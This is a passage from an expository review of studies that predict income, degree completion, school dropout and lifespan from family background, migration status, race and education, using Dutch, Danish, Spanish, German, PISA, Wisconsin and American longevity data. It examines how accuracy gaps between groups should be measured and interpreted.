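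Incomes can be more spread out among immigrants even without holding parents' income constant. Rebechi, Rohde and Anderson (2022) found that immigrants were more likely than non-immigrants both to be poor and to be in the top 1 percent. By contrast, they found that having a father of high socioeconomic status raised average household income, but raised the chance of reaching the top 1 percent even more. Researchers who compare only group averages would miss both patterns.

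### Dutch children at the two ends of the scale

*Who Gets Ahead?* (De Vries, 2026), the largest study of how widely incomes vary around their predicted values, uses Dutch registers to link 1.7 million people born in the Netherlands between 1980 and 1989 to 91 facts about their families. These include the parents' income, wealth, education, occupation, health costs and contacts with the police, the origins of parents and grandparents, and how aunts and uncles fared. The outcome is household income from age 30 onward, averaged over all available years and ranked within each birth year. De Vries trained gradient-boosted trees on 80 percent of the people and tested them on the rest.

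The model's $R^2$ was 0.172, about 55 percent higher than that of a model with parental income alone. It still predicts individuals' ranks poorly, with a typical error of about 26 ranks, compared with about 29 for guessing the middle rank for everyone. An ordinary linear regression on the same variables reached an $R^2$ of 0.157, so the extra information about families improved the predictions much more than the flexible algorithm did.

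An average over everyone hides what happens to people with the lowest and highest predicted incomes. De Vries ranked people by predicted income and then looked at their actual incomes.

| People ranked by predicted income (de Vries) | Ended up in the bottom fifth | Ended up in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 0.5 percent | 72% | under 1% |
| Lowest 20 percent | 42% | 6% |
| Highest 0.5 percent | 5% | 64% |
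| If family made no difference | 20% | 20% |

The average income rank is 17 in the lowest group and 78 in the highest, a difference of about 146,000 euros a year in gross household income. Yet 28 percent of the least advantaged people rank above the bottom fifth, and 36 percent of the most advantaged rank below the top fifth. Few of the most advantaged people end up in the bottom fifth, and even fewer of the least advantaged reach the top fifth.

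Whether the most or the least advantaged people are easier to predict depends on the outcome. Suppose a model assigns everyone in a group that group's actual rate. Its Brier score for predicting who reaches the top fifth would be below 0.01 for the least advantaged, almost none of whom do, and 0.23 for the most advantaged. For predicting who ends up in the bottom fifth, the scores would be 0.20 and 0.05. The least advantaged are thus much easier to predict for the first outcome and much harder for the second. Kuikka's finding that people with less educated parents are harder to predict concerns employment and unemployment, and it could well have been reversed for an outcome that few of them ever attain.

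A social programme could more realistically target the 20 percent of people with the lowest predictions than the lowest 0.5 percent. Of those selected, 42 percent would end up in the bottom fifth. Because both groups are a fifth of the population, the programme would also reach 42 percent of the people who end up there and miss the other 58 percent. With predictions based on parental income alone, it would reach 36 percent.

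These groups don't match any single category such as "children of poor parents". The lowest 0.5 percent are disadvantaged in almost every respect. Their parents' average income rank is 5, a third grew up with their father present, and the police had suspected 58 percent of the fathers of a crime, compared with 5 percent of fathers in the broad middle of the scale. De Vries calculated how much each kind of information changed the predictions. Parental income, wealth and the extended family account for nearly all of the advantage at the top, but for about 24 of the 34 ranks by which predictions at the bottom fall below the average. Many smaller disadvantages make up the rest.

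Migration background, one of these smaller items, accounts for about one rank of the 34. This figure is the average change in the prediction when migration background is added to each possible combination of the other variables. About a fifth of the sample has a migration background, which here means a parent or grandparent from abroad. These people make up 30 percent of the lowest 0.5 percent of predictions, 52 percent of those between the fifth and tenth percentiles, and 16 percent of the highest 0.5 percent. Many of them therefore have low predicted incomes but are outside the extreme group whose outcomes vary least. These shares don't measure how often the model was right about people with a migration background. The main sample excludes people born abroad.

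### Predictability as a measure of social rigidity

Sociologists are interested in how well such models work because it can show how rigid a society is. If a person's income can be predicted from the family they grew up in, position in that society passes from parents to children. *Social Rigidity Across and Within Generations* (Zheng and Cheng, 2025) measures rigidity by how well earlier experiences predict later status.

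One study used American panel data, which follow the same people over many years, and about 4,000 predictors to forecast wages, incomes and occupational status in middle to late adulthood. The models' predictions were about 10 to 50 percent better than guessing the average, depending on the outcome. Wages and occupational prestige were more predictable than total personal income or family income, which also depend on things like a partner's earnings. Zheng and Cheng extend this approach by comparing predictability across racial and gender groups. In their interpretation, if men's mid-life wages were easier to predict than women's, men's positions would be more firmly determined by their earlier circumstances.

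Hastings and Parolin (2026), in *Rags or Riches?*, apply a similar idea to whole countries. They predicted adult outcomes from childhood circumstances, using surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and South Korea that other researchers had already made comparable. Education was more predictable than economic outcomes, and poverty was far more predictable in the United States than elsewhere. In a conference abstract for the paper, they report that reaching the top tenth was most predictable in Germany and that $R^2$ reached 0.35 but was often much lower.

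How rigid a country appears depends on the outcome. The United States is the most rigid for poverty and Germany for high incomes. Some of the American result may reflect how common poverty is there, since a rare outcome leaves a model less variation to explain. Upward mobility was the least predictable outcome in all five countries, partly because of how it is defined. It means ending up higher than one's parents, so the measure already subtracts the parents' position, which is the best predictor.

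The most common measure of income mobility is the rank-rank slope, which is how many ranks a child's income rises, on average, for each rank of the parents' income. Ranks have the same spread in both generations, so if the relationship is a straight line, the $R^2$ from predicting a child's rank from the parents' rank is the slope squared. De Vries finds a slope of 0.33 for the Netherlands, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.11, almost exactly what the model with parental income alone achieved. Hastings and Parolin argue that predictability is a separate dimension of inequality, which the usual measures of mobility don't fully capture, but it can add something new only when researchers use more predictors, allow for relationships that aren't straight lines, or study outcomes such as poverty.

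A country's measured rigidity depends heavily on method. Other recent estimates of the Dutch slope lie between 0.16 and 0.23, and de Vries traces the difference to how the studies measure income. Squaring those slopes gives an $R^2$ of only 0.03 to 0.05. Depending on the method, the Netherlands can resemble France or the United States, or appear as open as Scandinavia.

Economists who study inequality of opportunity treat inequality as unfair to the extent that circumstances of birth can predict it. Valentini, Brunori and colleagues (2026) put income inequality across Europe in 2019 at 39 points on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 100 means that one person has all of it. Circumstances of birth predicted 23 of those points, and the country where a person was born accounted for 64 percent of the predictable part. Much of this presumably arises because average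 incomes are far higher in some countries than in others. The result is strong evidence that birthplace matters, but it's little help in judging whether a model could predict which of two Romanians in Germany has the higher income.

### When low predictability is not openness

Models could predict outcomes badly for the children of immigrants or of less educated parents for several reasons. One possible reason is that family holds those children back less, which would fit the view that outcomes are easier to predict when people's chances are more rigid. A researcher has to rule out the other explanations before drawing that conclusion.

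The first is that people's incomes are unstable. A yearly income consists of a long-run level and a fluctuation around it. If the fluctuations have nothing to do with family background, then

$$R^2_{\text{year}} = R^2_{\text{long run}} \times \frac{\text{variance of long-run income}}{\text{variance of yearly income}}$$

Suppose family background explains 20 percent of the variation in long-run income in two groups. Short-term fluctuations make up 10 percent of the variance of yearly income in the first group and 40 percent in the second, where more people have temporary jobs. The $R^2$ for yearly income is then 0.18 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. The lower figure makes the second group look more socially mobile, but family background matters just as much for its members' long-run income, and their incomes are less secure.

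In De Vries' data on about 330,000 people born in 1980 and 1981, $R^2$ was 0.139 when the outcome was a single year's income and 0.174 when it was the average of all available years. $R^2$ also rose with age, from 0.130 for incomes at ages 30 to 33 to 0.158 for incomes at ages 38 to 41. A group whose members settle into steady work later than others will therefore seem less tied to its family background if researchers measure everyone's income at 30.

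Instability may also explain why parental income became less predictive of young adults' incomes in the United States among people with the same level of education (Bloome, Dyer and Zhou 2018). Bloome, Dyer and Zhou speculate that the causes may be a longer transition to adulthood, less secure work and more volatile incomes. Over the same period, growing educational inequality and rising returns to education tied people more closely to their parents' position. Overall persistence therefore stayed about the same, so the change does not mean that poor children have better chances.

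Groups defined by their parents are also hard to compare because each contains only a narrow range of backgrounds. If the Dutch slope of 0.33 holds at every level of parental income, parental income gives an $R^2$ of 0.11 across the whole population, but only about 0.005 among children whose parents are between the 40th and 60th percentiles, because their parents' incomes differ so little. The typical error is about 27 ranks in both cases. A table of $R^2$ by parental income could therefore be misread as showing that the middle fifth lives in a society twenty times as open as everyone else's. Comparing errors in ranks avoids this mistake.

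Poor data can also make a society look more open than it is. When de Vries replaced parental income with the full set of family information, $R^2$ rose from 0.126 to 0.261 for education and from 0.039 to 0.105 for violent crime. A researcher who had only parental income would have concluded that family explains very little about who is suspected of violence. Additional data don't always help this much. Removing all information on education from the Dutch model lowered its $R^2$ for income by just 0.1 percentage points, because the other variables already contained most of that information. In the American part of Hastings and Parolin's study, adding race, wealth and parental imprisonment improved predictions only slightly.

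Missing records are more likely to distort a comparison when they are concentrated in one group. Outcomes of aunts and uncles are among the three most important kinds of information in the Dutch model. They are missing for nearly a quarter of the sample, often because the registers don't identify the grandparents. De Vries keeps these people in the sample and marks the information as missing. Many of them are probably children of immigrants, whose grandparents never lived in the Netherlands. The model would then have less information about their families than about other families, and their incomes could look less predictable even if family affected them just as much.

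High predictability is also hard to interpret. Zheng and Cheng's models became significantly more accurate when they included income, employment and occupation early in a person's career. This is evidence that careers are hard to change once they have begun, but that kind of rigidity could exist even in a society where parents made no difference. The weak attachment that Castro and colleagues predict well by age 29 fits this description, since family background added little. The phrase "across and within generations" in Zheng and Cheng's title reflects the distinction between family influence and rigidity within a career, but a single score for all predictors together does not separate the two.

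A good prediction from family background does not show that the family's advantages caused the outcome. De Vries applied the model to people whom Dutch parents had adopted from abroad. Growing up in a more advantaged family raised their incomes, but by 70 percent less than the pattern among children raised by their birth parents would suggest. Part of the link between family background and income in the model must therefore come from before the adoption, including genes, or from ways adoptees' lives differ from other people's. Whether to call that part rigidity is a matter of definition, but redistributing parental income couldn't be expected to remove it.

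Comparing siblings avoids some of these problems. The correlation between siblings' incomes captures everything they share, whether or not a register records it, so it sets an upper limit for any model that uses only information common to siblings. In the Dutch data this limit is about 0.30, and the 91 family variables account for a little over half of it. Researchers could calculate the same correlation separately for children of immigrants and children of natives. If a model predicted income less well for immigrants' children but the sibling correlation was the same in both groups, the most likely explanation would be that the registers contain too little information about immigrant families. If the correlation was also lower for immigrants' children, it would seem that either family matters less for them or their incomes are less stable. Averaging incomes over more years could help to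 tell which.

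## Education outcomes by migration background and parental status

The Dutch registers also let researchers follow a whole school year into adulthood. *Beyond Parents?* (Garcia-Bernardo, Jaspers and colleagues, 2025) predicts which of 188,011 children who finished primary school around 2010, at age 11 or 12, would have a degree by 2023. About 38 percent had one, from either a research university or a university of applied sciences. Family background makes a large difference on average. Among children with at least one highly educated parent, 64 percent completed a degree, compared with 19 percent of those whose parents had only finished primary school.

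The predictions use what the registers contained just before Dutch schools sorted these children into vocational and academic tracks. They don't use school marks or test scores.

### A network of parents, classmates and neighbours

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues tested whether data on the people around a child improve the prediction once data on the parents are included. They linked each child to parents, siblings, grandparents, household members, classmates and neighbours, and trained three models on this information. Two of them, logistic regression and the more flexible gradient boosting, require the child's surroundings to be summarised as averages, such as the mean income of the classmates' parents.

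The third model, a graph neural network, uses the links between people directly. It describes each person with a list of numbers and then updates every child's list by mixing in the lists of the people linked to that child. It does this twice, so information can pass from a classmate's parents to the classmate and then to the child.

The study's main measure is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), the correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

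| Tested on 37,603 children (Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues) | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all children | 69.3% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| MCC, all children | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| MCC, children without a registered father | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Predicting that nobody would complete a degree would be right for 61.6 percent of the children. The network improves on that, but it makes only 247 more correct predictions than logistic regression. Most of the predictive power comes from the parents. Adding their education and income to a few basic facts about the child raised the MCC from 0.19 to 0.32, and adding everything about the household, relatives, school and neighbourhood raised it only to about 0.35. Schools and neighbourhoods may still matter a good deal. Well-off parents tend to live in well-off neighbourhoods and send their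 children to schools with similar families, so data on the parents already contain much of the same information.

Each row of the table shows the prediction gap between models, which is 0.02 for all children and 0.08 for the 5 percent whose father had died or was not recorded in the registers. The gap was largest among children without a registered father who were girls or had less educated mothers. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues leave this pattern for later research to explain, because a prediction gap doesn't identify what the simple model missed.

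Even the best model has an MCC of 0.25 for children without a registered father, compared with 0.35 for everyone. This accuracy gap of 0.10 is smaller than the simpler model's gap of 0.16.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the measure. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues warn that comparing predictability across subgroups is misleading when completion rates differ, so they don't report the AUC by subgroup. But the warning applies at least as much to the MCC, which they do report. In the invented unemployment example at the start, where the model's error rates are the same in both groups, the MCC is 0.42 at a base rate of 10 percent and 0.53 at 30 percent. If children without a registered father complete a degree less often, their MCC could be lower even if the model works equally well for them.

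The study's appendix charts results for children of Dutch, Turkish, Surinamese and Moroccan background, but the study draws no conclusions from them. It describes outcomes as persistently hard to predict, particularly among disadvantaged groups, and suggests that this is partly because the registers lack information on parenting, friendships and other factors.

As in de Vries' study, the registers probably contain less about immigrant families. The models' data included whether a child was a first- or second-generation migrant but not the country of origin, and the network's internal summary of the children suggests that those with a migration background have fewer grandparents on record. The father's education was known for only 54 percent of all children and the mother's for 62 percent, mainly because the records are incomplete for older people.

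### Who finishes a degree in Denmark

Denmark admits students to higher education through one central system, mostly by ranking them on their school grades. Applicants can also ask for a second ranking, in which university staff judge them on things like work experience and essays. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could rank students better. The model was trained on 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016 and used to predict which of the 47,404 students admitted in 2017 would finish the programme they had started. About a third of the students admitted in 2017 did not finish.

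The grade average and the programme a student entered together gave an AUC of up to 0.65. Logistic regression on more detailed grades reached 0.685, and a transformer reached 0.696. Adding the parents' income, wealth and education, and whether the student was of Danish origin, to the logistic regression left its AUC at 0.685.

Information about parents was by far the best predictor in the Netherlands but added almost nothing in Denmark. Much of the difference probably comes from the grades, which already reflect what a family has done for a child by age 18. The Danish study also covers only people who got into higher education. Among them, children of less educated parents are probably more similar to their fellow students than the two groups were at age 12.

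### ABROCA

To compare groups, Nielsen and colleagues used a measure called *ABROCA*, short for absolute between-ROC area. An ROC curve shows how a model performs at every possible threshold. For each share of graduates that the model wrongly flags as dropouts, the curve gives the share of real dropouts that it catches. The AUC is the area under this curve. ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups:

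$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| \text{ROC}_1(t) - \text{ROC}_2(t) \right| dt$$

Here $t$ is the false positive rate. If the model ranks people equally well in both groups at every threshold, the curves coincide and ABROCA is 0.

ABROCA can pick up differences that the AUC hides. Suppose a strict threshold wrongly flags 20 percent of graduates in each group and catches 60 percent of native dropouts but only 40 percent of immigrant dropouts. A looser threshold wrongly flags 40 percent of graduates in each group and catches 70 percent of native dropouts and 80 percent of immigrant dropouts. If each group's ROC curve joins these points with straight lines, both groups have an AUC of 0.70, but ABROCA is about 0.07. A university with few places on a support programme would use the strict threshold and miss a larger share of immigrant dropouts than of native dropouts.

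The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so ABROCA doesn't show which group the model predicts better. They also inflate ABROCA in small groups, because chance differences between the curves add up instead of cancelling out.

This matters in the Danish study because it calculates ABROCA within each programme and then averages the results, giving larger programmes more weight. The 2017 students were spread over 842 programmes, with an average of 56 students in each, including about six immigrants or children of immigrants. Perhaps two of those six dropped out. With so few people, much of the measured gap could be due to chance.

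Nielsen and colleagues compared natives with first- and second-generation immigrants, and students above and below the median on an index of their parents' income, wealth and education. In both comparisons, most of the models were about as unequal as the rankings Denmark already uses. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, was somewhat more equal, but it was the least accurate of the models using detailed grades. The small programmes distort the results of every ranking method in a similar way, so this comparison between methods is more trustworthy than any single ABROCA value.

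The study also divided students into five bands by predicted chance of graduating. Within each band, actual graduation rates showed no statistically significant difference between natives and immigrants or between the two parental-status groups. But with roughly 1,000 students of foreign origin per band, the test could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points. Error rates did differ, generally to the disadvantage of immigrants and students with lower parental status.

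Errors of this kind would be harmful if the models were used to cut admissions by 10 percent, as Nielsen and colleagues consider. Of the students whom the existing rankings would reject, 57 percent graduated. Using logistic regression instead would lower that share to 47 percent, and using the transformer would lower it to 44 percent.

### Finding struggling pupils and excellent ones

A study from Spain's Canary Islands shows how the direction of an accuracy gap can depend on which pupils the model is used to identify. In *AI-fairness and equality of opportunity*, Marrero, Marrero and colleagues (2024) predicted pupils' sixth-grade mathematics results from their third-grade results. They then checked how many of the pupils who finished in the bottom or top quarter had been predicted to finish there. A second version of the model also used family and school circumstances, including parents'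 education and immigrant status.

| Recall (Marrero and colleagues) | Mother with higher education | Mother without | Not immigrant | Immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter, earlier result only | 40% | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| Bottom quarter, circumstances added | 32% | 59% | 50% | 46% |
| Top quarter, earlier result only | 58% | 42% | 51% | 48% |
| Top quarter, circumstances added | 63% | 35% | 51% | 53% |

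The model is better at finding struggling pupils when their mothers have less education, and better at finding excellent pupils when their mothers have more. It misses children who do unexpectedly badly or well for their background. De Vries' Dutch income data implied the same kind of reversal between the bottom and the top of the income scale.

When the model includes all the circumstances, a scholarship scheme based on its predictions would identify 63 percent of the top pupils with highly educated mothers and 35 percent of other top pupils. Leaving out the mother's education narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because third-grade results already differ by family background.

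Marrero and colleagues propose removing the part of the third-grade test result that family and school circumstances can predict. They describe the resulting model as fair. Recall is nearly equal for the top quarter, at 47 and 49 percent, but for the bottom quarter it is 51 percent for children of highly educated mothers and 43 percent for the rest. A remedial programme using this model would miss more struggling children of less educated mothers than one using the unadjusted test result.

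The gaps for immigrants are only 2 to 4 points, and they change direction when the model includes family circumstances. Between 20 and 40 percent of families didn't return the questionnaire about these, so the comparison may leave out many of the families schools know least about.

### Quitting a spelling exercise in Germany

Rzepka, Simbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness of In-session Dropout Prediction*, studied a much smaller outcome, whether a pupil quits an online homework exercise before the end. Their data cover 181,792 sessions from March and April 2020 on a German platform for spelling and grammar. The model updates its prediction after each sentence a pupil completes, so that the platform could offer help before the pupil quits.

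The platform doesn't record family background, so the researchers relied on a voluntary survey that 2,749 users answered. They treated a first language other than German as a sign of migration background. To measure family background, they asked whether either parent had a high school diploma and how many books there were at home.

The table shows the difference in false positive rates between groups for the most accurate model, a neural network. A false positive here is a pupil who finishes the exercise after the model predicted that they would quit. A negative number means the group named first has a lower false positive rate.

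| Sentence reached (Rzepka and colleagues) | Other first language, compared with German | Parents without a diploma, compared with those with one | Under 10 books, compared with over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | −4 points | 0 | −10 |
| 10 to 19 | −5 | −3 | −13 |
| 20 to 29 | −3 | +3 | −8 |
| 30 to 39 | −4 | +5 | −7 |
| 40 to 49 | −4 | +4 | −16 |
| 50 to 60 | −2 | +13 | −21 |

The model makes slightly fewer false alarms for pupils whose first language isn't German. It initially performs about equally well whether or not pupils' parents have a diploma, but in the longest sessions it does worse for pupils whose parents have none. It does better throughout for pupils with fewer books at home. Parental education and the number of books at home are both common measures of family background, but they give opposite results for the longest sessions, so a study using only one of them would reach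 a conclusion that depended on which it chose.

Rzepka and colleagues observe that the model becomes more accurate and less fair as a session goes on, and they see this as a trade-off. A simpler possible explanation is that the later rows of the tables describe a different, and probably small, group of pupils. An exercise has ten sentences, and the platform adds more only when a pupil makes mistakes, so only pupils who have made many mistakes reach sentence 50. The tables include no margins of error, and a 13-point difference that appears only in the last row could be chance.

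### Models moved between countries

School systems, companies and governments may also use models that somebody else trained on other people. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, tested how this affects accuracy, using the 2015 round of PISA, an international school survey and test. They trained a random forest to identify the top tenth of pupils in science, using 165 facts about the families, schools and attitudes of 5,712 American pupils. They then applied the model in 65 countries.

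Balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50 percent, was 71.6 percent in the United States. The average across countries was 60.2 percent, with 74 percent in Sweden and 50 percent in Indonesia. The American model did worse in countries that scored lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index, a strong correlation of 0.86.

To test whether school results are harder to predict in poorer countries, Li and colleagues trained a new model in each country on that country's own pupils. These local models did as well in poor countries as in rich ones, so the pupils were just as predictable. The American model did worse in poorer countries because the patterns it had learned did not fit pupils there. For example, enjoying science and aiming for a good career go with high marks in the United States but much less so in less developed countries.

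Some of the American model's errors may come from how the researchers filled in pupils' missing answers. They used the American median, as a user without local data might have to. For a pupil in Vietnam, the American median for family possessions could be far off.

The study compares countries and doesn't report results for immigrants within any of them. A child of Vietnamese parents at an American school has American teachers and classmates, so the American model may fit that child better than it fits pupils in Vietnam. But if achievement is associated with different factors in immigrant families than in native families, a model trained mostly on natives would also mispredict immigrants' achievement, though less severely than a model applied to another country. PISA asks pupils where they and their parents were born, so researchers could test this.

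### Wisconsin's early-warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted every public middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The state education department calculated these predictions from more than 40 facts, including test results, absences, race and family income. School counsellors used the predictions mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

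In Wisconsin, 94 percent of White students and 75 percent of Black students graduated on time in 2019–20. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of predictions from a system that labels the state's students by their risk of not graduating on time. Students labelled low-risk were more likely to graduate on time (97 percent) than those labelled high-risk, but 70 percent of the high-risk students did too.

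Perdomo and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that life outcomes are hard to predict, but the difference is smaller than it looks. If every pupil were in one of these two categories, and 90 percent graduated overall, the labels would give an $R^2$ of about 0.16, slightly below the best result for school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. The underlying scores are more fine-grained than the labels and may predict graduation better.

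The scores were more accurate for non-White pupils than for White ones. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar pattern for pupils with disabilities and for those poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school lunches. They warn that this difference in accuracy could still have given White pupils higher priority than non-White pupils with the same real risk.

As an invented example, suppose that 25 percent of non-White pupils with a predicted dropout risk of 25 percent drop out, but only 15 percent of White pupils with the same prediction do. The scores are more accurate for the non-White pupils. But a White pupil with a real risk of 15 percent has the same place in the queue as a non-White pupil with a real risk of 25 percent, and is ahead of a non-White pupil with a real risk of 20 percent.

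A group can have more false alarms even when predictions for it are more accurate. When one group's graduation rate is 19 points lower, even well-calibrated scores will tend to flag more of its members as high-risk, including more of those who go on to graduate.

To test whether the predictions helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just above the high-risk threshold with those just below it. The two groups are almost identical, apart from the label and whatever schools did because of it. The label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 percent, so it may have had no effect. Similarly, in a trial with 73 schools in three other Midwestern states, an early-warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no measurable effect on grades or suspensions.

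One reason may be that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and didn't systematically record what help pupils received.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and adding facts about individual pupils to a model that already included their school and district improved its predictions only slightly. They calculate that directing help to pupils in the schools and districts with the highest risk would have raised graduation by at least as much as using individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that this approach would also be easier to act on.

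The calculation assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If help works much better for those closest to dropping out, individual scores would be more useful. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues advise against applying it to a place like New York City.

### Direction and size of the gaps

| Study | Groups | Measure | Predicted better | Size |
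|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrero and colleagues, bottom quarter | Mother's education | Recall | Less educated | 13 points |
| Marrero and colleagues, top quarter | Mother's education | Recall | More educated | 16 points |
| Marrero and colleagues, both quarters | Immigrant status | Recall | Varies | 2 to 4 points |
| Rzepka and colleagues | First language | False positive rate | Other than German | 2 to 5 points |
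| Rzepka and colleagues | Parents' diploma | False positive rate | Varies | 0 to 13 points |
| Rzepka and colleagues | Books at home | False positive rate | Fewer books | 7 to 21 points |

The first two rows are for the model that uses only the earlier test result. The Danish gaps are missing because ABROCA doesn't show which group is predicted better. The Wisconsin result compares racial groups, which include many people without a migration background.

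In the two studies that measured both migration and family background, the gaps by migration background were mostly smaller. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern might not hold elsewhere. In the Canary Islands, parents' education accounted for 44 percent of the inequality in third-grade results that pupils' circumstances could explain, and immigrant status for 0.03 percent. A model is less likely to treat groups differently when their results are similar. Where immigrants' children do much worse at school than natives' children, the same model could easily produce gaps by migration background as large as those by the mother's education. Separating migration background from family background would require results for immigrants' children with highly educated and less educated parents, which none of these studies reports.

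## Length of life by race, education and income

Two American studies found that models predict length of life less well for disadvantaged groups. The studies defined these groups by race and by people's own education or income, not by parental socioeconomic status or migration background.

### Forecasting deaths after 50

*The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) uses the Health and Retirement Study, which follows a representative sample of Americans over 50. The data cover about 40,000 people between 1992 and 2018, according to *Mortality research and forecasting* (Myrskylä, 2025). More than 150 predictors describe people's childhoods, health, habits, work, wealth and social ties.

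The researchers compared 12 models. The most traditional was Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies a person's risk of dying at any given time. Others used many decision trees or deep neural networks. The machine-learning models were about as accurate as the traditional ones. *The Limits of Predicting Individual-Level Longevity*, an earlier abstract (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2024), reports that the best average AUC was 0.87, for models that included information that changes over time. Even so, the models left most of the variation in individual lifespans unexplained.

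*Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, reports that predictions were less accurate for men, non-Hispanic Black people and people with little education. The pattern appeared in the AUC and in the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the years of follow-up, and it held for every model the researchers used. A single badly chosen algorithm is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But all the models were trained on the same survey, which may contain less useful information about these groups.

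Age complicates the comparison because most of the accuracy of a model like this comes from age. A model that uses only age will rank a 90-year-old as more likely to die soon than a 55-year-old, which is usually right. Yan (2025), in *Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI*, used the same American survey to predict deaths between 2008 and 2019. The best model used 61 characteristics and had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a model with only age and gender. In a European survey the improvement was even smaller, from 0.806 to 0.815.

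If fewer men than women reach 90, men's ages in the survey will be closer together, and their AUC could be lower even if the model is equally good at comparing two 70-year-olds. The Brier score is also hard to compare across groups because it depends on how many people in each group die. Comparing people of the same age would better test whether some groups' lives are harder to predict.

### Men born in the same year

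Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, removed the effect of age by studying about 121,000 American men all born in 1910. The 1940 census recorded the men's education, income, occupation, race, marital status and housing when they were 29 or 30. Breen and Seltzer linked these records to deaths between 1975 and 2005, trained a combination of algorithms on three quarters of the men, and used it to predict the age at death of the rest.

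The $R^2$ was 0.013, lower than the scores for eviction and layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge. Most predicted ages at death fell between 76 and 82, although the men died at ages from about 65 to 95. Results were similar for men born in other years between 1900 and 1920, and for a sample that included women.

Yet the average differences between groups were large. Men with a college degree lived nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling. To see how both can be true, split the variance in age at death, $Y$, into a part between groups and a part within them, where $G$ is a person's group:

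$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\text{E}[Y \mid G]) + \text{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid G)]$$

Suppose a tenth of men have degrees and live three years longer on average than the rest, and ages at death have a standard deviation of 8 years within both groups. The variance between groups is 0.1 × 0.9 × 3², or 0.81, and the variance within them is 64. Having a degree therefore explains 1.2 percent of the total variance, and knowing who has one reduces the typical error in predicting age at death by less than three weeks.

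Breen and Seltzer also scored the model separately by race, education and income. It explained a smaller share of the variation among Black men, men with low incomes and men with little schooling. In their summary for general readers, *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, they conclude that the most disadvantaged people live shorter and less predictable lives.

### A lower average and a wider spread

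Early deaths can lower a group's average lifespan and make lifespans within the group more varied. Most people die in old age, so each death at 50 lowers the average and is far from it. The World Economic Forum (2020) describes an American study in which about 13 percent of participants with at most a high school degree died early, compared with about 5 percent of college graduates.

The invented example below uses similar shares. In both groups, some people die at around 50 and the rest at around 80, with a standard deviation of 10 years around each age.

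| | More educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| Die at around 50 | 5% | 15% |
| Die at around 80 | 95% | 85% |
| Average age at death | 78.5 | 75.5 |
| Typical error if the model predicts the group's average | 11.9 years | 14.7 years |

The model has the correct average for each group and equally good data on both, but its typical error is nearly three years larger for the less educated. More training data wouldn't help. The gap would close only if the records contained information identifying the people who will die early. If that information identified all of them, the typical error would fall to 10 years in both groups.

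A wider spread also lowers $R^2$. Suppose marital status accounts for 5 squared years of variance within each group. That is 3.5 percent of the variance among the more educated and 2.3 percent among the less educated, even though marriage makes the same difference in years for both groups.

In the study the World Economic Forum describes, 9 percent of Black participants and 6 percent of White participants died early. Among those with at most a high school degree, 13.5 percent of Black participants and 13.2 percent of White participants did. So if early deaths make Black Americans' lives less predictable, much of the racial gap in predictability may also be a gap by education.

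### Real variation or poorer records

Early deaths can't be the reason Breen and Seltzer's model explained less for disadvantaged men, because their data exclude men who died before about 65. Breen and Seltzer think disadvantaged men's lifespans were probably more uncertain in reality, and cite their large samples as support. Large samples make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out errors in the data.

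The 1940 census describes some of these men poorly. Its income question covered wages and salaries, so a prosperous farmer could appear to have a low income, and the low-income group may include very different people. Schooling was one of the two best predictors, but a year in a segregated Southern school often meant fewer months of teaching than a year elsewhere. Black men also worked in a narrower range of occupations, so occupation gave the model less information to tell them apart.

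Linking errors would have a similar effect. If a fifth of one group's records were linked to the deaths of unrelated men with similar names, the group's $R^2$ would fall by more than a third, even though nothing about the men's lives had changed.

Better measurement can explain much more of the variance in length of life. In *Socioeconomic Inequality in Longevity*, Bingley, Kreiner and Serena (2026) used Danish registers to study people born between 1942 and 1944. They combined education, income, occupation and wealth at age 38, plus IQ scores from military tests for men. Together, these measures explained 12 percent of the variance for men and 8 percent for women, two to six times as much as income or education alone. Wealth explained more than any other single measure, 8 percent for men and 5 percent for women.

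These figures are much higher than the American ones, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the Danish study counts deaths from age 40 onward and estimates how long people lived after 78, where its data end. Social position explains more of the variation for Danish men than for Danish women, whereas the American survey models, which use much more than social position, are less accurate for men.

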